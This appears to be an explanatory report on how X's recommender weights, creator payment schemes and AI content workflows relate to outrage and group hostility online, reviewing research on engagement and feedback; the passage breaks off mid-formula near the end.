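# How recommender rewards shape what people make with generative models

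## What is a recommender's reward, and how does it reach someone using a generative model?

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X each run a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. For most people, this has replaced a list of the newest posts from accounts they follow. These systems rely heavily on predicted engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares, clicks and watch time that a post will probably get from a given user. Ordering posts this way is called engagement-based ranking. A post that scores badly reaches almost nobody, so the ranking matters a great deal to creators (anyone who publishes on a platform).

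Many creators now use generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video from a written request. The companies that develop these models have rules about what the models may produce. The platforms where creators post have their own rules, along with recommenders that direct attention, and sometimes money, to posts. It isn't obvious which of these most influences what people make.

### How a feed is built

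X's recommender is the best one to examine. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. It first did so in 2023 and did so again in January 2026. In August 2026 it added the weight given to each kind of reaction.

The recommender first collects candidate posts. X (2026) describes two sources in the documentation for its For You feed. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search of posts from all other accounts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing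 muted words.

A model based on xAI's language model Grok-1 then estimates, for every remaining candidate, the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, open it, follow its author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. The model's input is the user's history and one candidate at a time, so a post's score does not depend on the other candidates. A separate step combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an anonymous blogger's close reading of the August code, estimates that a few thousand candidates go in, 50 come out of the ranking, and 35 reach the screen. The ranking returns 15 extra because a final safety check may remove some.

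*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found the same arrangement of many separate predictions and a weighted sum in the company's earlier code, from 2025.

### The formula

For one user and one post, the score is

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight the platform has given that reaction. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People at the company choose the weights.

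An invented example shows how much hangs on that choice. Suppose a calm post has a 5% chance of a like from some user and a 0.5% chance of a reply. A provoking post has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 10, the calm post scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the provoking post 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The provoking post wins easily. If both weights are 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.050, and the calm post wins. To find where the order flips, keep the like weight at 1, call the reply weight w, and set the two scores equal:

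0.05 + 0.005w = 0.02 + 0.03w

which gives w = 1.2. Any reply weight above that puts the provoking post first.

The provoking post benefits if provocation draws more replies, even though no term in the formula refers to anger. It would still benefit if an engineer had picked the reply weight of 10 only because replies look like conversation.

X's real weights are not far from the invented ones. These are the main values from the August 2026 release, as listed by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like":

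| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| User copies the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply counts ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the example, so the provoking post would still score higher, 0.16 to 0.05. In the 2023 code, the ratio was 27. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the old weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and notes that X kept the additive formula when it replaced the model that makes the predictions. It also notes that a platform can easily change this layer.

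The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past events. In August, some people compared the weights for a report (−234) and a like (0.5) and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained in a note added on 14 August, which Antipov relays, that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On a typical post, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

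The penalty for "not interested" does more to hold back the provoking post. At the August weights that post leads by 0.11, and dividing 0.11 by the penalty of 43.2 gives about 0.0025. The lead therefore disappears if the model's predicted probability of a "not interested" mark is about a quarter of a percentage point higher for the provoking post than for the calm one. So a high reply weight alone doesn't determine which post ranks higher. A provoking post has to draw replies from people who won't also ask for less of the same, and whether outrage does that is an empirical question.

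After the sum, the system makes several corrections. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a 25% discount on posts from accounts the user does not follow. The provoking post would drop to 0.12 if a stranger wrote it, still well ahead of the calm post's 0.05 from an account the user follows. But if the user and the calm post's author follow each other, X raises the reply weight on original posts from 5 to 20, which puts the calm post slightly ahead, at 0.125. A second post by the same author in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. To give newcomers a trial, the system can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. Someone who posts in bulk from one account therefore gets shrinking returns with any given reader, but has a chance to be seen with a new account.

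X changes these numbers often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reviews every version with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, examines the newest release, from about the start of December 2026. The like weight is now 0.708, and the "not interested" weight has gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in steps since August. If an ordinary reply still has weight 5, it now counts about seven times as much as a like, a lower ratio than before but still enough to rank the provoking post higher. X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, when a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post." The provoking post would lose nearly all its score if it received that label. But the last switch for the rule is missing from the public code, so Mick can only guess that it is on.

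That gap shows that published code can be trusted only so far. Outsiders cannot check that it matches what runs on X's servers, as readers immediately complained under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The code is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of the exact numbers applied to a user on a given day, and it is not evidence of the weights used at TikTok, YouTube or Meta.

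### From the ranking objective to the creator's reward

A recommender system's ranking objective is the quantity it is built to maximise. On X, this is roughly the weighted sum above. The ranking objective is different from what the company wants and from what the creator gets, though the three are easily confused.

The company mostly wants people to keep coming back. Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in it. Platforms also factor in predictions of quality, because clickbait and spam get clicks but drive users away. Engagement is a convenient proxy for what the company wants. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds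 amplify outrage*, objects that it is a poor proxy even for interest, since people also react to posts that make them angry.

The creator receives the recommender reward, which consists of reach, visible feedback and money, but never sees the score. Reach is the number of people who were shown the post. Visible feedback is the likes, replies and new followers the post brings. Money depends on additional rules, and not every creator gets any.

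These parts can favour different posts. If 10,000 people see each invented post and behave as predicted, the calm post gets 500 likes and 50 replies, and the provoking post gets 200 likes and 300 replies. A creator who cares about likes will prefer the calm post, while one who watches the reply count will prefer the provoking one. With a reply weight of 10, a creator who watches reach will also prefer the provoking post, because the system will show it to more people.

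Payment schemes determine which of those numbers people are paid for. The large platforms set the basic designs of their schemes in 2024 or earlier, but they often change the rates and entry conditions.

YouTube gives creators 55% of the revenue from ads on their ordinary long videos. Ads for short videos run between clips, so since 2023 YouTube has pooled that revenue, allotted it largely by share of views, and let creators keep 45% of their allotment. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which opened in 2024, pays for qualifying views of original videos longer than a minute, at a rate that depends on factors such as watch time. In late 2024, Facebook merged several older schemes into one that pays for videos, photos and text posts according to their performance. X at first paid creators from the revenue on ads shown among the replies to their posts, but in late 2024 it switched to paying them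 according to engagement from its paying subscribers.

A scheme that pays per view gives the two invented posts the same amount for 10,000 views, so any advantage to the provoking post comes from the ranking. A scheme that pays for replies gives the provoking post six times as much for the same number of views, and the ranking also brings it more views. A scheme that pays for likes and replies added together slightly favours the calm post, by 550 to 500, though the ranking may outweigh that.

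Nearly all these schemes require a minimum number of followers or views and have rules about originality, some of which platforms have tightened against mass-produced AI material. Creators also make a lot of money outside these schemes by selling sponsorships, earning commission on links, or sending readers to a shop or a paid newsletter. The platform doesn't pay this income, but it still depends on how many people the creator reaches.

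### Inside an AI content operation

An AI content operation is a repeated process in which a person or firm generates posts with AI, publishes them and adjusts to the results. For example, someone who runs an account about local history might start with an old photograph of a demolished station. She asks a language model for a short text with a strong first line and gets five drafts. She uses another generator to make images or narration. She picks a draft, perhaps edits it, and posts it. A day later she sees on the statistics page that the post blaming the council for the demolition did four times better than her other posts, so she asks the model for more like it.

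Software can now take over any of these steps. Chat assistants propose topics and write drafts, and other models make pictures, narration and video. Scheduling tools publish to several platforms at set times, and platform dashboards supply the figures. An AI agent, a model that can use other software over many steps, can connect all these steps while a person sets the goal and then checks on it occasionally.

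The reward affects this loop without anyone retraining a model. In the simplest case, the owner keeps the prompts whose posts did well and drops the rest. She needn't know anything about reply weights or intend to make anyone angry. She can also state the goal in the prompt by asking for a post that will get people arguing.

Since August, X users have had a more direct route, which is to give the model the ranking code. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said users can put the source code into any language model together with their own account data to learn what affects their posts' visibility. Mick reads each release with Claude and ends with a list of what the algorithm likes and dislikes. Within days of the August release, the trade press had also turned the weights into advice. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting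 strategies*, passed on Business Insider's ranking of which reactions are worth most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had raised the risk of gaming when the first version came out in 2023. Somebody had to read the code then, but a creator can now paste it into a model and ask for a post that fits.

Two kinds of rules apply at different points in this process. One is developer policy, the rules and built-in refusals an AI company applies to the use of its models, which takes effect when someone prompts a model and it produces a draft. For example, a model may decline to write a racist caption or a fake quotation from a politician. Once the text exists, the developer usually has no control over where it goes or how often the owner posts it. Someone who runs an openly downloadable model on their own computer may be able to remove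 the refusals.

Platforms decide separately whether a post is allowed, whether it can be recommended and whether it can earn money, and these policies start to apply when the post goes up. On X, a post can be visible to the author's followers but absent from everyone else's feed, because the safety system runs 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. X also automatically checks replies for "llm slop", where "slop" is a common but disputed name for low-effort AI content made in bulk. A post that passes every check may still earn nothing if the account isn't eligible for payment.

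Both sets of rules mainly prohibit things. They allow the station photograph with either a nostalgic caption or one about the crooks on the council. The owner then learns from the ranking and the payments which version to make again. Her own taste also influences her choice, as do her politics if she has a cause and isn't doing this for the money.

The clearest way to find out which of these forces decides what gets made would be to change one while holding the others fixed. If creators with the same models make different things after a platform changes its recommender's weights or its pay, the reward is causing the difference. If output shifts when a developer tightens its model's refusals, and people don't switch to another model, then developer policy has more influence than the council caption suggests.

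## Does ranking by engagement favour outrage and hostility between groups?

Even if people react more to hostile posts than to other posts, engagement-based ranking won't necessarily show them hostile posts more often than a neutral feed would. The order also depends on the weight a platform gives to each type of reaction, including complaints such as "not interested".

Researchers usually treat the reverse-chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from accounts the user follows, as neutral. It is neutral only in that it doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement, so people who follow angry accounts will still see angry posts.

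Studies separately measure two kinds of hostility, moral outrage and out-group animosity. Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong and blame for whoever seems responsible. A passenger who is furious about a cancelled flight expresses outrage without attacking a rival group. Out-group animosity is hostility toward a group one does not belong to, such as the opposing party. Someone who jokes about how stupid the other party's voters are expresses animosity with little moral complaint. Political posts often contain both.

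### Do people react more to hostile posts?

The most often cited figure comes from *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), which draws on 2,730,215 posts by American news outlets and members of Congress on Facebook and Twitter (now X), mostly from 2016 to 2020. The researchers counted the words in each post that referred to the poster's own political side and to the other side, using lists of politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". They also counted positive words, negative words and "moral-emotional" words, which carry both a moral judgement and a feeling.

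Each additional out-group term was associated with 67% more shares, on average. Terms for the author's own side had no reliable association with shares. A negative word was associated with 14% more shares, a moral-emotional word with 10% more, and a positive word with 5% fewer.

Rathje and colleagues describe the 67% as a rise in the odds of sharing. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20% of readers share a post, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Raising those odds by 67% gives about 0.42, which corresponds to a probability of 29%, so the share of readers who pass the post on would rise by less than half. But the model behind the figure doesn't actually estimate odds. It has roughly this form:

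log(shares) = a + b × (number of out-group terms) + other factors

The average b is about 0.51, and e^0.51 is about 1.67, so the 67% is a proportional rise in shares. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares gets about 167 with one out-group term and about 279 with two.

The rise per term was much larger for members of Congress (99%) than for news outlets (41%). It was similar on the two platforms and for the two parties.

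These findings are correlational. The model controls for factors such as the author's number of followers and whether the post had a link or a picture, but not for the importance of the news. One of the most-shared posts in the data was a liberal outlet's bare announcement that President Trump had been impeached, which Facebook users shared 82,886 times. Its wording isn't hostile, but "Trump" counts as an out-group term. Rathje and colleagues reasonably reply that each out-group term also predicted more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. Many of these posts therefore did make people angry, but readers can be angry about an event as well as about a hostile post.

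The number of shares also depends on how many people saw the post, and by 2020 both platforms were ranking their feeds. If the ranking favoured posts about opponents, it would have raised their share counts even if each reader was no more likely to share them. The 67% figure therefore doesn't separate the effect of ranking from readers' own willingness to share.

The older finding on moral-emotional words has the same weakness and has held up less well. Brady and colleagues (2017) studied Twitter debates on contentious topics in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. According to the literature review in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, they found about 20% more retweets for each moral-emotional word, an effect called moral contagion. Rathje and colleagues found half that, 10%, in a larger dataset. In *Reconsidering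 evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found that the moral contagion model performed no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each message. Their result shows that a predictor can look meaningful in this kind of data when it isn't, though it doesn't prove that moral language has no effect.

Experiments on headlines avoid much of this problem. Upworthy, an American site known for its catchy headlines, used to test several headlines for the same story on random groups of visitors, so the event and the audience were the same for every version. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues analysed 43,932 of these headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025). Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and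 the two together by 9.9%. Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, but negativity about in-groups raised them by only 1.6%.

This is the best evidence that hostility toward other groups causes people to react, and the effect is modest. An earlier analysis of the same archive, *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, reported about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings, a click rate of around 1.5%. Raising that rate by 14.1% adds about two clicks per thousand showings. The gain is still worth having for an outlet that only has to reword a headline, or for someone who can ask a language model for twenty versions.

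Upworthy may not be typical, though. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint covering more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, found no average effect of negative language on engagement. The effect differed widely between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained the differences. In follow-up experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on readers' goals. Those who wanted credible information saw negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while those who wanted to enjoy themselves sometimes found it more appealing. These tests concern negative wording in general, so they don't contradict the 14.1% for negativity about out-groups, but the variation between platforms makes it risky to apply a figure from one site to others.

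Sharing may also work differently from clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) matched 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with posts on Facebook and Twitter, and found that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. This effect also varied by site and platform.

### When solidarity does better

Hostility doesn't always attract the most engagement, even in American politics. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, examined 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan politicians, commentators and news outlets in July 2024. A gunman shot Donald Trump on 13 July, and Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign on 21 July. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to classify whether each post expressed solidarity with the author's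 own side or hostility toward the other side, which is a more direct measure than counting names. They then compared engagement between posts with and without each.

| Extra engagement for posts with | 5–12 July | After the shooting | After Biden withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity, conservative accounts | 36% | 53% | 26% |
| Hostility, conservative accounts | 43% | 20% | 51% |
| Solidarity, liberal accounts | 20% | 3% (not significant) | 91% |
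| Hostility, liberal accounts | 47% | 55% | 79% |

Each party's supporters responded most to solidarity just after their own side's crisis, and most to hostility in the other periods. But hostile posts kept an advantage of at least 20% throughout, and among liberals the effect of hostility did not weaken when solidarity surged. The study is good evidence that hostility is not always the strongest driver of engagement, but weaker evidence that hostility stops driving engagement in a crisis.

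Kyrychenko and colleagues tested the American pattern in Ukraine in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (2024), using posts from Facebook and Twitter. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, solidarity became a dominant predictor of engagement with Ukrainian accounts, while hostility toward the out-group became less engaging. An invasion is an extreme case, but the result suggests that the 67% figure is specific to the United States in a period when Americans disliked the other party more than they liked their own.

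### Does ranking show people more of it?

To test the second claim, researchers have to compare what a recommender selects with what the same user would have seen without it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Twitter in February 2023.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a site that pays people for small online jobs. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed while hiding them from the user. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. For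 political tweets, the user also judged how far left or right the tweet was, whether its author expressed animosity toward the other side, and how it changed the user's own feelings about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The differences between the feeds are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed ordinarily vary. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one.

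| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Animosity toward an out-group | +0.24 |
| Distance from the political centre | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
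| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking showed users angrier and more hostile tweets than they would have seen from their own choice of accounts. The effect was largest for anger in political tweets. Because readers might misjudge an author's emotions, the researchers also had GPT-4 rate the tweets, and the pattern was the same. Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), whom Milli and colleagues cite, also found in a separate audit of Twitter that the ranked feed contained more emotional tweets than the chronological one.

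The last two rows of the table show that users were slightly happier with the ranked feed overall, but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. At least for politics, this counts against the explanation that people simply like this material and follow too few accounts that supply it. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. This is the gap between stated preference (what users say they want to see) and revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want). If Milli and colleagues had asked only about tweets in general, they would have found hardly any gap.

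The researchers then tried ranking by stated preference. Each of the roughly twenty tweets a user rated scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity, and users felt better after reading it.

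However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two parties didn't differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. People apparently object to hostility mostly when they are its target, so a feed built from their stated wishes could be calmer but also more one-sided.

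Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied. In one variant, the researchers broke ties according to whether a tweet contained out-group animosity, which greatly reduced hostile content without raising the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per user, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform would have far more civil posts by opponents to choose from.

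The main comparison has limits too. Participants were younger (53% were under 35) and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They rated the top ten tweets one by one, while Bouchaud and colleagues found that people see about 30 in an ordinary session. Twitter's ranked feed also included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, so part of the difference may come from those additions rather than from reordering. The comparison could also understate the effect of ranking. Recommendations influence whom people follow, so they may already have led participants to angrier accounts, and the people behind those accounts may have learned from feedback to express more outrage. Either would make the chronological feed angrier as well.

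### Values, replies and party

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of strangers' posts by looking only at posts from accounts that users follow. They examined which of these posts X promoted into the For You feed, using data from September and October 2024. The 715 American participants matched the US population in ethnicity, gender and party.

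This study measures values instead of anger. Participants rated the personal importance of 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, including tradition, caring, achievement and protecting nature. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values in each post. X tended to promote posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and to demote posts expressing caring, dependability or concern for everyone.

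The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the feed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people follow accounts that broadly share their values. It was −0.15 for the posts X amplified. So although the pool of posts suited users fairly well, X's ranking tended to pick the ones that suited them less.

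To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at which posts people reacted to. These are the correlations with people's own values, by party:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tended to like and repost posts they agreed with. Replies showed almost no such tendency, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts they disagreed with. The researchers suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, and X counts those replies as interest and shows them more such posts, which prompts more replies. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called this a "feedback loop of outrage baiting".

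The amplification result is fairly solid. A preregistered replication again found a clear difference between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for the explanation is much weaker. The data on personal reactions consist of 961 events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of the reactions, about 65, were replies. Correlations of −0.07 and 0.06 from so few replies are weak evidence. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger test that could establish cause.

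The party difference could also have a simpler explanation. The posts that drew the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranking trained on everyone's reactions would therefore fit Republicans better, even if Democrats never wrote angry replies. Epstein told 404 Media that he couldn't yet say whether the cause was the supply of right-wing posts or a difference in how people react.

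A post can clash with a reader's values without being hostile. A polite post in praise of tradition may do so, for example, without being rage bait, which is content made to provoke anger because anger brings reactions. The audit by Milli and colleagues remains the more direct evidence on hostility. Andrew Myers's claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too strong, because in the paper's own figures that pattern appears only in replies, and only among Democrats.

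### Which reactions carry the effect?

The evidence from Epstein and colleagues is thin, but other studies also link replies to hostility between groups. Rathje and colleagues found that on Facebook, terms for the out-group strongly predicted comments, shares and the "angry" and "haha" reactions, while terms for the author's own side predicted "love". Facebook had announced in 2018 that it would give more weight to comments and reactions to bring people closer together. Rathje and colleagues suspect that this change helped hostile posts, though they had no data on the ranking itself.

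Replies can strongly affect ranking even when they are rare, because they carry more weight than likes. If 6.8% of reactions are replies, the share found on X, and the rest are likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total under the 2023 weights, when a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Under the August 2026 weights, they would supply about 42%. This is only a rough guide, since the real formula uses predictions, but it suggests that a few angry replies could outweigh many likes from contented users.

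When the paper came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed about the mechanism but said X no longer favours replies in this way. He said that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to rage bait, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X gave replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts in July, and rage bait fell by an order of magnitude.

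That is an unusually frank admission, but Bier gave no figures or definition of rage bait that would let anyone check whether it fell. In the August code, replies between users who follow each other get the ordinary reply weight plus 15, which makes their weight four times as large, not fifteen times. A reply to anyone else still counts far more than a like. The change helps conversations between friends compete with strangers' quarrels, so a fall in rage bait is plausible. The results from 2023 and 2024 describe older versions of the ranking, so their exact size may no longer hold.

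### Video platforms

Most of this evidence concerns written political posts. Findings on video, which makes up a large part of what people watch and of what creators now generate, are less consistent.

In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) studied 397,897 news videos from 2024 on 7 Korean and 16 American YouTube channels. They trained a model to judge from a video's title and thumbnail whether it condemned someone else's morals, then compared videos, controlling for channel, length and date. In the United States, strong condemnation was associated with nearly twice the views, 2.3 times the likes and three times the comments. In Korea, it was associated with 4% more views, 16% more likes and 73% more comments. These are upper bounds, because they compare a video to which the model assigns a 100% probability of containing condemnation with one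 to which it assigns 0%.

Views depend partly on YouTube's recommendations, so it helps to compare comments and likes per view. In the United States, condemnation went with three times the comments and nearly twice the views, which is about 57% more comments per view. The figure for Korea is about 66%. Likes per view were only 18% higher in the United States and 12% higher in Korea. The two countries differed greatly in how many extra views went with condemnation, but viewers in both responded in much the same way, mostly by commenting. This supports the first claim outside the United States and outside plain text, though the evidence is correlational and limited to news. Moral praise went with fewer views and fewer comments in both countries.

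As Milli and colleagues point out, studies have found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them. These studies followed long-standing criticism that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

The pattern also differs between TikTok and Instagram. For *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, Yuan and Chang (2025) collected about 2 million TikToks and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 American election campaign. Posts about the economy far outnumbered those about abortion or immigration on both platforms, but posts about abortion and immigration still spread widely on TikTok. On Instagram, posts about the economy did well, and they too contained moral language. Posts about cryptocurrency used the language of loyalty and authority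 more than posts on any other topic, often to present regulation as government overreach.

A moralised topic that spreads on one platform may not spread on another. Yuan and Chang attribute this partly to TikTok readily showing people videos from accounts they don't follow, but the two audiences also differ, and the study has no neutral feed for comparison. It also measures moral language only in captions, so it misses what people say and show in the videos, and it doesn't separate outrage from other moral appeals.

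None of these studies measured watch time, which matters a good deal for video. According to a 2021 press report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's ranking predicted whether a user would like a video, whether they would comment, and how long they would watch. A viewer may leave a furious comment on one video after ten seconds and swipe away, but watch four minutes of a calm repair video without reacting. A ranking that weights watch time heavily enough would place the repair video higher.

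## Do people change what they post when the rewards change?

A ranking that favours angry posts shows people more of the angry posts that already exist. It may also lead creators to make more of them, which would be a supply-side response.

### Learning, copying and selection

A reward can change what gets posted in three ways. Creators may learn from their own results and make more of whatever did well. They may copy what succeeds for others. Or there may be selection, where no creator changes what they make, but those whose work suits the reward join or stay while others quit.

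Figures for a whole platform can't distinguish creators changing what they post from creators quitting. Suppose 100 creators each post once a day, and 20 of them post outrage. If 40 of the calm creators quit, outrage makes up 20 of the remaining 60 posts, or 33%. If nobody quits but 13 calm creators switch to outrage, it makes up 33 of 100 posts, which is also 33%.

To detect selection, researchers have to follow individuals and count who leaves. To separate learning from copying, they need to change either the feedback a person gets or what that person sees from others, but not both. Randomly assigning people to a reward prevents them from choosing the one that suits them, though they can still quit afterwards.

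It also matters whether people post more or post something different. If likes make everyone post 10% more of everything, a platform will contain more outrage, but outrage will make up the same share of posts.

### Feedback and outrage on Twitter

The fullest evidence on outrage comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a classifier on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. It was right about 75% of the time, and its labels matched those of expert raters about as well as the experts' labels matched each other.

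They then ran it on the tweet histories of 7,331 users, totaling 12.7 million tweets. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger who was violently removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane in 2017. The researchers treated the two groups as separate studies and registered both analyses in advance.

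The main test was whether the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received one day predicted how many outraged tweets the user posted the next day. The model controlled for the user's follower count, how often they tweeted, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. The last control matters because people who get more feedback tend to tweet more of everything.

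When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues call this effect small but suggest that it could build up over time and across a network, which they didn't measure. They also found that recent feedback had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer, which they interpret as a sign that these users had already done most of their learning. If so, the 2–3% understates how much feedback changes a person over the years.

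Feedback above a user's recent average predicted more outrage in both groups. Feedback below it predicted less outrage in the Kavanaugh group but had no reliable effect in the United group. A missing like is harder to notice than a like, so people may pick up outrage more easily than they drop it. When the researchers repeated the main analysis for negative tweets in general, the effect was weaker in the Kavanaugh group and absent in the United group, so the result seems to apply more to outrage than to general negativity.

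Group norms had a separate effect. Brady and colleagues estimated the political leanings of the people each user followed and the people who followed them. Users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the user's own ideology. These users also responded less to feedback. A user's own ideological extremity did not affect their response to feedback.

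The proposed explanation is that someone surrounded by outrage can already see what the group approves of, so likes add little information. People may also have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that they no longer look for approval each time they post.

None of this establishes cause. Angry people may choose extreme networks, for instance. The researchers also inferred the norms from ideology, because they could not measure outrage in the tweets of 27 million connected accounts. A two-day scandal could raise both the feedback on the first day and the outrage on the second. The results held in models that allowed for events on particular days, but they can't capture everything that happens to one user.

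Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a mock Twitter network and scrolled through 12 political tweets. For one group, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, and for the other none did. Each participant then chose 30 times between sharing an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each shared tweet got. More likes could mean a larger bonus payment.

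In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both groups. The group that had seen outrage initially chose it by odds of about five to one, while the neutral group leaned towards neutral tweets. The odds of choosing outrage then rose by about 10% per choice in the neutral group but only 4% in the outrage group. Extreme networks on Twitter showed the same pattern. The outrage group also had less room to increase because it already chose outrage so often, although comparing odds instead of percentages partly corrects for that.

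The second experiment rewarded whichever kind of tweet each group had seen, so the neutral group got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People evidently learn to choose calm posts as well as angry ones when those posts get more likes, so a platform that rewarded calm posts would probably get somewhat more of them.

These experiments show that feedback and norms can both cause people to change what they share, but the experiments differed from ordinary posting. All the participants were liberals, they chose from ready-made tweets instead of writing their own, and the researchers had told them to learn what the network liked. In the outrage group's feed, outraged tweets were also both more common and far more popular, with around 250 likes each compared with 25 for neutral ones, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people copy what is common or what is successful.

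Outside the laboratory, it is harder to isolate copying. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which people whose feeds changed went on to share fewer toxic posts. The number of toxic posts a person shares can be written as

toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per post viewed × proportion of shares that are toxic

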